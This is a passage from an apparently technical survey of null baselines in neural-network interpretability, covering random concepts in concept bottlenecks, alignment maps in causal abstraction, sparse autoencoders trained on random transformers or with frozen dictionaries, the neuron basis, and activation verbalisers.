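The class score, 5a₁ + 3a₂, then equals 2c₁ + c₂. The bottleneck loses no accuracy even though its concepts mean nothing. In general, if concept scores are linear in m activations, m random concepts can almost always reproduce any linear classifier on those activations exactly. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations before its final layer, so 2,048 random concepts would be enough. High accuracy with that many concepts is therefore no evidence that they are the right ones.

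One response is to limit how many concepts can contribute to each class. With only c₁ or only c₂, no weight can reproduce 5a₁ + 3a₂. Five random directions in 2,048 dimensions capture on average about 0.24% of the squared length of the classifier's weight vector, whereas five relevant concepts could capture much of it. The limit works less well if the five concepts are selected from a very long list, since some random directions will fit better than others. A fair null would therefore use an equally long list of random directions and the same limit per class.

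The same weakness can affect scores for concepts that a method discovers in an existing network. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) examines methods that give each class a set of concept directions and an importance value for each direction. Measuring faithfulness requires a surrogate, a rule for predicting the network's outputs from the explanation. The closer the predictions are to the real outputs, the better the score.

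The surrogates for two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, first try to reconstruct the network's activations. ICE's surrogate reconstructs them from the concept scores and passes them to the rest of the original network, while ConceptSHAP's trains a two-layer network to do the reconstruction. Both can therefore recover much of the information the black box uses, even if people can't understand the concepts. Neither surrogate uses the importance values, so replacing them with random numbers would not change its score.

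Kumar and Ahuja propose as a null that an explanation with random concepts should score as less faithful. They report that the earlier surrogates fail this check, while their own measure, SURF, passes it. SURF uses a linear surrogate without a reconstruction step, includes the importance values, and counts errors on every class instead of only the predicted or correct one. Several methods with good published scores and convincing pictures turned out to be unfaithful by this measure.

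The linear surrogate makes sense in the final layer, where each class score is a linear function of the activations. Kumar and Ahuja also defend it by arguing that a surrogate should be no more complicated than the reasoning we expect of the reader. If it takes a trained network to get from the concepts to the output, the concepts alone do not explain the output.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

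Interchange interventions copy part of a network's internal state from one run to another. They appear to solve the main problem with probes, because they test what the network does with the information. Wu and colleagues trained their proxy models to put each concept in a fixed slice of activations. In an ordinary network, researchers don't know where each concept is, so they train a map to find it.

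In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study what happens when this map becomes more powerful. Their main language-model example uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm first checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, stores the answer in a variable, and then outputs the other name. If the network works this way, replacing its stored answer with the opposite answer from another sentence should switch the name it predicts.

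An alignment map φ takes the activations of a layer to an equally long list of new coordinates. It must be a bijection, meaning that different activations always get different coordinates and the map can be reversed. Some of the coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable. To swap the variable, the researcher applies φ to the activations from both sentences, copies these coordinates from the source to the base, and maps the result back:

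h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source) )

The network then computes its output from h′. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only φ, to make the output after each swap match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new sentence pairs where the two outputs match. A high value is supposed to show that the network implements the algorithm.

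#### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any bijection, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would make the rest of the network give any required output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
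- The network solves the task.

The second condition matters most for understanding the result, because if every input has its own activations, φ can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input, put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the others. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new combination of coordinates to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that such activations exist. This construction does not depend on how the network itself solves the task.

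The theorem does not apply to an untrained network that cannot do the task, because such a network fails the last condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding. But we need experiments to find out whether φ can align an algorithm with a random network.

#### Perfect scores on random weights

The experiments used orthogonal linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, and RevNets, which are reversible neural networks. On a small multi-layer perceptron with random weights, a RevNet reached over 80% accuracy for an algorithm that checks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. Random guessing would give about 50%.

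The results for the task with the names are more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each map on a million swaps. RevNets perfectly aligned randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, but RevNets could still align them after training, though less well than before. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet found a near-perfect alignment at every stage they tested, including before the first step.

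High interchange intervention accuracy therefore does not show that a network implements an algorithm if the alignment map is as powerful as this RevNet. The swaps did intervene on the network and changed its output as predicted, but the ability to do the task came from the RevNet.

In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the test sentences were new but the names in them also appeared in training. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently learned how to handle particular names. The result also suggests that using different names for testing makes the test harder to pass without restricting φ, though it comes from one task and one model.

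In practice, even RevNets cannot find every alignment the theorem guarantees. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50%. A RevNet fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly but not the full set of 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

### Does a linear map restore the test?

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. In the experiment with the names, alignment under linear maps tracked the 410-million-parameter model's performance much more closely and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. Linear maps also make sense under the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions in their activations.

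The best evidence for the restriction comes from networks with a known algorithm. Let A, B and C each stand for whether a pair of items is equal. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always have the same value but use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the steps of the first formula and store them in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the other about 0.75. In a network trained on the second formula, linear maps again gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the other about 0.65. RevNets gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so their scores did not show which algorithm each network used.

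Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis but that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can compute part of the answer themselves. Evidence is also growing that networks store some information non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. A linear map could miss such a variable, so a low score would not show that the network lacks it.

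*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies by drawing on the philosophy of computation, where Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements any computation if the definition is loose enough. The paper accepts that an unrestricted map can count as a minimal form of implementation, since it gives perfect control over the network. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do because it has little to do with how the network handles information. The experiment with new names supports this argument, because it distinguished the trained model from the random one even with a RevNet as the map. Linear maps have some justification on this view, since later layers can easily read information that is linearly available, but the right restriction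 may differ between systems and tasks.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can find features that a trained network does not use, which weakens the case for relying on linearity alone. Its example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are".

A network with two activations shows how this works. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be −1 because every subject is singular. The network ignores g, and outputs "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. Now choose the new coordinates:

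u = g

w = n − g

A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 0. If we replace u with the +1 from a sentence about a woman and map back, we get g = 1 and n = w + g = 1, so the network outputs "are". The reverse swap gives n = −3, so the network outputs "is". The network seems to choose the verb by gender, but the link between gender and verb comes only from the map.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the two can be unrelated. They prove that an invertible linear map can always connect such directions if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and tightly enough clustered. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the example, swapping a single rotated coordinate can move n by at most 1, from −1 to 0, so it cannot make n positive. If the two groups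 were further apart in g, a rotation would also work.

Tests on real language models used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a general linear transformation to two coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. On Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Ordinary rotations had a weaker but still noticeable effect.

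The other case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable for carrying the one. Replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable with the network, but the slightly more flexible maps did so with high accuracy. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions the map had found, however, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Addition apparently doesn't depend on the dimensions the map found, although language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

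An untrained network might not reveal this problem, since the direction that steers the verb from singular to plural may exist only because of training. The rule about men and women is a better null here. Like random tags for probes, it tests the method on the trained network with a target the network should not contain. If a type of map can align a network with such a rule, a high score for a plausible algorithm is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

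## Do sparse autoencoder scores separate learned features from random ones?

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for structure in a network's activations without labels or a proposed algorithm. An SAE can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to test for, but researchers can judge it only by scores. Three kinds of null baseline test how informative those scores are: an SAE trained on a language model with random weights, an SAE whose own directions are partly random, and the language model's individual neurons, used without an SAE.

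### How a sparse autoencoder works

The case for SAEs starts from the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have activations. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and overlapping directions interfere little with each other because only a few concepts are present at once. A single activation therefore mixes many concepts, which an SAE is meant to separate.

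An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the weights z in the dictionary sum, and the decoder adds up the weighted directions, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction x̂. For activations x, the weights are:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function f sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts W_enc, b_enc and the directions. Researchers call each entry of z, together with its direction d, a latent. In the original design, training minimises this loss:

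L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many latents. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild them exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 times the third, with a penalty of 2λ, so the loss favours the third direction. Researchers hope that such a direction lowers the penalty because the network uses it for some concept, but the loss doesn't measure whether the network does so.

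Newer designs control sparsity directly. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in z.

### Four scores and their chance levels

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

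x̄ is the average activation, so an SAE that always returns the average scores 0 and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1. An SAE can score 1 without explaining anything about the network. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one latent at a time, by acting as a lookup table with an entry for every possible activation.

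In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". A model then uses the description to predict which passages in a test set activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 test passages, half that activate the latent and half random passages that do not, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

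Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The researcher finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether changing the latents has the intended effect on the model. In a sentence about Paris, for example, the researcher replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and decodes the result back into the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others. An edit that does nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, for a score of 0.5. SAEBench reports 0.87 for a method that learns its directions from the labelled facts.

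### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

To find out whether the scores depend on what a language model has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions and a noise control:

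- The first random version was the model's actual starting point, before any training.
- For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- The third was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment (token) at the model's input and output.
- The noise control kept all the trained weights but replaced the input embeddings with fresh random numbers every time a token appeared, so the same word never looked the same twice.

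Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored their descriptions with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the description. On the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlap across the layers, while the control stays near chance. Reconstruction scores show a similar pattern. The versions with matched means and variances were closer to the trained model than the model before training was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights.

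The random models score about as well as the trained one, although they have learned nothing. The control has trained weights but does not receive real text, and it scores near chance. In this comparison, the automated score depends more on whether the model receives real text than on whether it has learned anything.

One reason is that a latent can be easy to describe without being interesting. If a latent responds only to the word "because", a description of it will predict its activations almost perfectly. Such latents can also occur in a transformer with random weights, because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Information about the token can therefore survive many untrained layers, much as an untrained LSTM preserved the identity of neighbouring words in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

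#### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

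Entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, it rose from the early layers to the late ones, as we would expect if later latents represent ideas that many different words can express. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not grow with depth in the same way. Their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

However, high entropy is a good sign only when descriptions of the latents also predict their activations. Entropy was consistently high in the noise control too, where tokens had no stable embeddings and the latents were meaningless. Only the trained models had both high entropy and predictive descriptions. Heap and colleagues call entropy a preliminary measure of abstractness, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

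#### Why a random network's activations look sparse

They offer two hypotheses. One is that text is already sparse, since most words and ideas are absent from any given sentence, and that random networks preserve this. For a single random matrix W, the argument takes one line. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, then so is the output:

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the z's, so an SAE can find the same sparse code afterwards as before. The argument doesn't cover the non-linear steps in a real network, but in a toy example with three features represented in two dimensions, the structure remained after those steps too.

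The other hypothesis is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure. To test it, Heap and colleagues generated two datasets, one from known sparse features and one of Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, and passed both through a small random network. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs needed far fewer latents to describe the sparse data than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, so the random network made even the noise look sparse. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

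If this hypothesis is right, a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence of sparse concepts in either the model or the text. But the hypothesis fits poorly with one of the main results, that the SAEs' reconstruction errors in the noise control tended to grow from layer to layer. Under the hypothesis, we would expect activations to be easier to reconstruct in later layers. The result does not directly contradict the hypothesis, because the control had trained weights. Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis accounts for more of the effect.

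#### Cases where the random model did worse

The title of their paper overstates the result for small models. On Pythia-70m, the random versions had relatively low interpretability scores, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed only as the models grew. This agrees with an earlier finding by Anthropic (2023), reported by Heap and colleagues, that automated scores distinguished well between a trained and a random one-layer transformer.

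They also discuss a 2024 study of chess models, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They attribute this result to a difference between language and board games. In language, a rare word usually goes with a rare idea, so an SAE that detects words will seem to detect ideas. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, may not be rare in the same way or correspond to any single part of the input.

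The choice of score may matter as much as the kind of data. In a board game, researchers know the true state of the board and can check whether a latent tracks it. The automated test used for text measures only whether someone can describe when the latent is active. A latent that responds to a single input token would easily pass this test but would usually reveal little about the whole board.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

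Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE. Their null therefore tests whether the SAE has learned a good dictionary. It can't show whether the language model has learned anything, because all the activations come from a trained model.

#### Artificial data with known features

The first test used artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions, with varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. A true direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

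When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that learns features at several levels of detail) each reconstructed the data reasonably well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, which makes the experiment more convincing because it shows that the data contained enough information to find them.

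In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK also came first on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Its advantage seems to disappear on real activations, since partly random TopK SAEs remained competitive with fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplified data.

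#### Three ways to freeze an SAE

For real activations, they trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- The frozen encoder responds to fixed random combinations of activations. Training can adjust only the threshold for each latent and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position.

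The table gives the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

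The near-ties in the paper's headline comparison come from different baselines. The probing score of 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing, and the editing score of 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on probing. With five latents, the soft-frozen decoder is almost 13 points behind the trained SAE.

The frozen decoder's directions are also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so they tend to point where those activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and the probing score fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

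The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and some of its latents had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness". The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. All these scores come from a single training run and a sample of 200 latents, so we don't know how much of the 0.02 gap is noise.

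#### What the chance levels change

Some of the random dictionaries' results look less impressive when compared with chance. On the editing test, an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder scores 0.554, and the trained SAE scores 0.720. Most of the frozen decoder's score could therefore come from leaving facts unchanged, although Korznikov and colleagues describe its performance on this test as surprisingly good.

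At the other two test sites, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and the frozen ones score 0.48 to 0.52. One frozen decoder on Llama scored 0.485 on editing even though it had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score of 0.500. No dictionary at these layers did much better than leaving the model alone, so the similar scores are poor evidence that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

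In SAEBench's probing test, classifiers that used raw activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with no SAE, scored 0.65. The two studies differ in their details, so the comparison is rough, but the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder seem to score almost no higher than the raw activations. The fully trained SAE scores about 0.07 higher.

#### The significance tests

An appendix to the same paper compares the fully trained SAE with each frozen version across two SAE designs and three layers. It also uses two ways of drawing the random numbers for the fully frozen versions, which makes 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. If there were no real differences, a 5% significance level would produce about one or two such results in 30.

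The cases where it did not win are concentrated in one baseline:

| Baseline | Comparisons | Won on explained variance | Won on probing | Won on editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frozen decoder or frozen encoder | 24 | 24 | 19 | 20 |

The trained SAE usually beats dictionaries with a fully frozen part. The four editing comparisons it didn't win all come from JumpReLU on layer 19, where nothing scored much above 0.5. Each version also had only three runs, so the tests could miss a moderate difference, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that two versions perform equally well.

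These wins count against the claim that training makes no measurable difference to the scores, but they are compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good scores do not guarantee meaningful features. If a frozen decoder with random directions reaches 0.69 on probing, a score of 0.72 gives a researcher little reason to think the learned directions are the model's own concepts.

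#### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Since the closest ties involve the soft-frozen decoder, much depends on whether it counts as random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Let r be the starting direction and c the direction of some concept at right angles to it. Training can then move the latent to:

d = 0.8r + 0.6c

This direction still meets the limit, and its cosine similarity with the concept has risen from 0 to 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given concept would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a direction much closer to a concept than any that a random dictionary of that size would contain by chance.

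Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that the probability of an arbitrary concept lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more between a starting direction and the concept, but not the 0.6 in the example, which may be enough for a latent to respond to the concept and be used to edit it.

They also tightened the limit. The last column of this table shows the highest cosine similarity a latent could reach with a concept at right angles to its starting direction.

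| Minimum similarity to start | Explained variance | Probing | Editing | Highest possible similarity to concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 | 0.31 |

All three scores fall as the limit on how far the directions can move gets tighter, although the editing score is still 0.681 under the tightest limit. A similarity of 0.31 is still well above chance, so even this version has some freedom to learn.

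The choice of 0.8 came from an observation about ordinary SAEs. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. If so, a soft-frozen decoder is more like an ordinary SAE than a random one, and it is less surprising that the two score similarly. That would itself be a concern about SAEs, but it would also make the soft-frozen decoder a poor stand-in for a dictionary that has learned nothing.

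### The model's own neurons

An SAE adds a trained component to the model it is meant to explain. The null that removes this component is the model's own set of neurons. Each transformer layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and a neuron is one of its hidden units. If hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ the fixed list of numbers it adds to the residual stream, the MLP's output, apart from any constant, is:

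output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

This sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with activations in place of the z's and the w's in place of the learned directions, but it is exact and doesn't require training a second network. Reading the neurons is therefore like using the black box as its own explainer, as Wu and colleagues did when they skipped the further training of their proxy model. If neurons do as well as SAE latents on a task, the SAE is unnecessary for that task.

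Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. Anthropic's example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity was a main reason for training SAEs.

#### A weak version of the baseline

Earlier comparisons may have underestimated neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are", and the model was Llama 3.1 8B. They scored a circuit C by replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages:

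faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the full preference.

Previous work had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations h inside the MLP instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They explain that the MLP applies its non-linear step to each h separately, which gives the individual neurons a special role. The output coordinates have no such role, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of them. The same applies to the raw residual stream activations that SAEBench used for its probing baseline, so the score of 0.65 may understate what the model's own units can do.

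When Arora and colleagues chose components with Integrated Gradients, SAE latents gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, a more accurate method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The behaviour they tested, verb agreement, is simple, and the neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. But the result removes one argument for SAEs, that a network's behaviour is spread over too many neurons to trace.

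#### Are neurons readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are interpretable and that researchers misread the classic evidence to the contrary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

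According to the essay, many neurons look polysemantic because they start with one use and extend to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of triggers looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. These choices are a reason to use a null baseline, because a researcher who accepts related offshoots as part of one job may be able to find a main job for many directions that have none.

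The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were chosen at random.

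That 95% comes from a test much like the automated interpretability scoring used for SAEs, on which a soft-frozen decoder got 0.88 and random transformers did about as well as trained ones. It shows that the descriptions are accurate, but they could still describe something trivial. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and then simulated their activity from the descriptions alone, which recovered 73% of the repairable damage. A description does well on this test only if it captures the activity that matters to the model's predictions. Running both tests on the neurons of an untrained transformer would show how much of the first score depends on learning.

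The finding about weak activations may not extend to all models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number someone would have to deal with to trace a prediction by hand grew about twentyfold.

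#### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

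The usual interpretability scores for neurons and SAE latents test whether a description predicts when a unit is active. This example shows that a description can do well or badly on that test without capturing what the unit does.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

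Learned directions sometimes give better explanations than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image network AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is a much older design, and Cammarata reports that changes in architecture alone made the last layer of another early image network almost fully interpretable, so the two results may both be correct.

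In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their triggers and outputs, without further training, and used them to steer language models and detect harmful text. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods, so the extra training seems to have added little for steering. For detection, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

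## Do verbal descriptions of activations say more than the input does?

Each neuron or SAE latent has one fixed description, and a researcher has to combine many of these for every new input. In activation verbalisation, a language model (the verbaliser) receives the activations of another model (the target) and describes them in words, usually in answer to a question.

The natural null baseline gives a language model the target's input text but no activations. If its answers are as good as the verbaliser's, the verbaliser's score is no evidence that the activations revealed anything beyond the text. On questions from earlier work, this baseline did as well as the best verbaliser. On questions that could not be answered from the text, the same verbalisers drew mostly on information in their own weights.

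### From activations to answers

Suppose a target model reads a film review, and we save its activations at three positions in layer 18. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the verbaliser a prompt with the layer number, three placeholders and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" They then add each saved vector v to the verbaliser's own activation h at one of the placeholders:

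h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The verbaliser is not given the review, so any information it has about the review must come from the three vectors.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, can use a copy of the target model as the verbaliser, without further training. They insert the activation from a single position into a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) instead trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations, and inserts the activations from every position in a layer. Activation oracles are verbalisers trained in much the same way on a wider range of tasks.

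A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a verbaliser that writes a free-form description z of an activation h without being given a question. A second model R reconstructs h from z alone, and training reduces the error ‖h − R(z)‖². In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model went on to write.

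Anyone who read the line might guess the same word, so the description alone is weak evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers therefore changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is better evidence of planning.

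### Questions that the text already answers

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether verbalisers convey privileged information, which someone can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested Patchscopes and LIT on simple facts. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. As the null baseline, they gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model.

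The table shows the share of correct answers. The first six rows are for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both target and verbaliser.

| Task | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
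| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Average, Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

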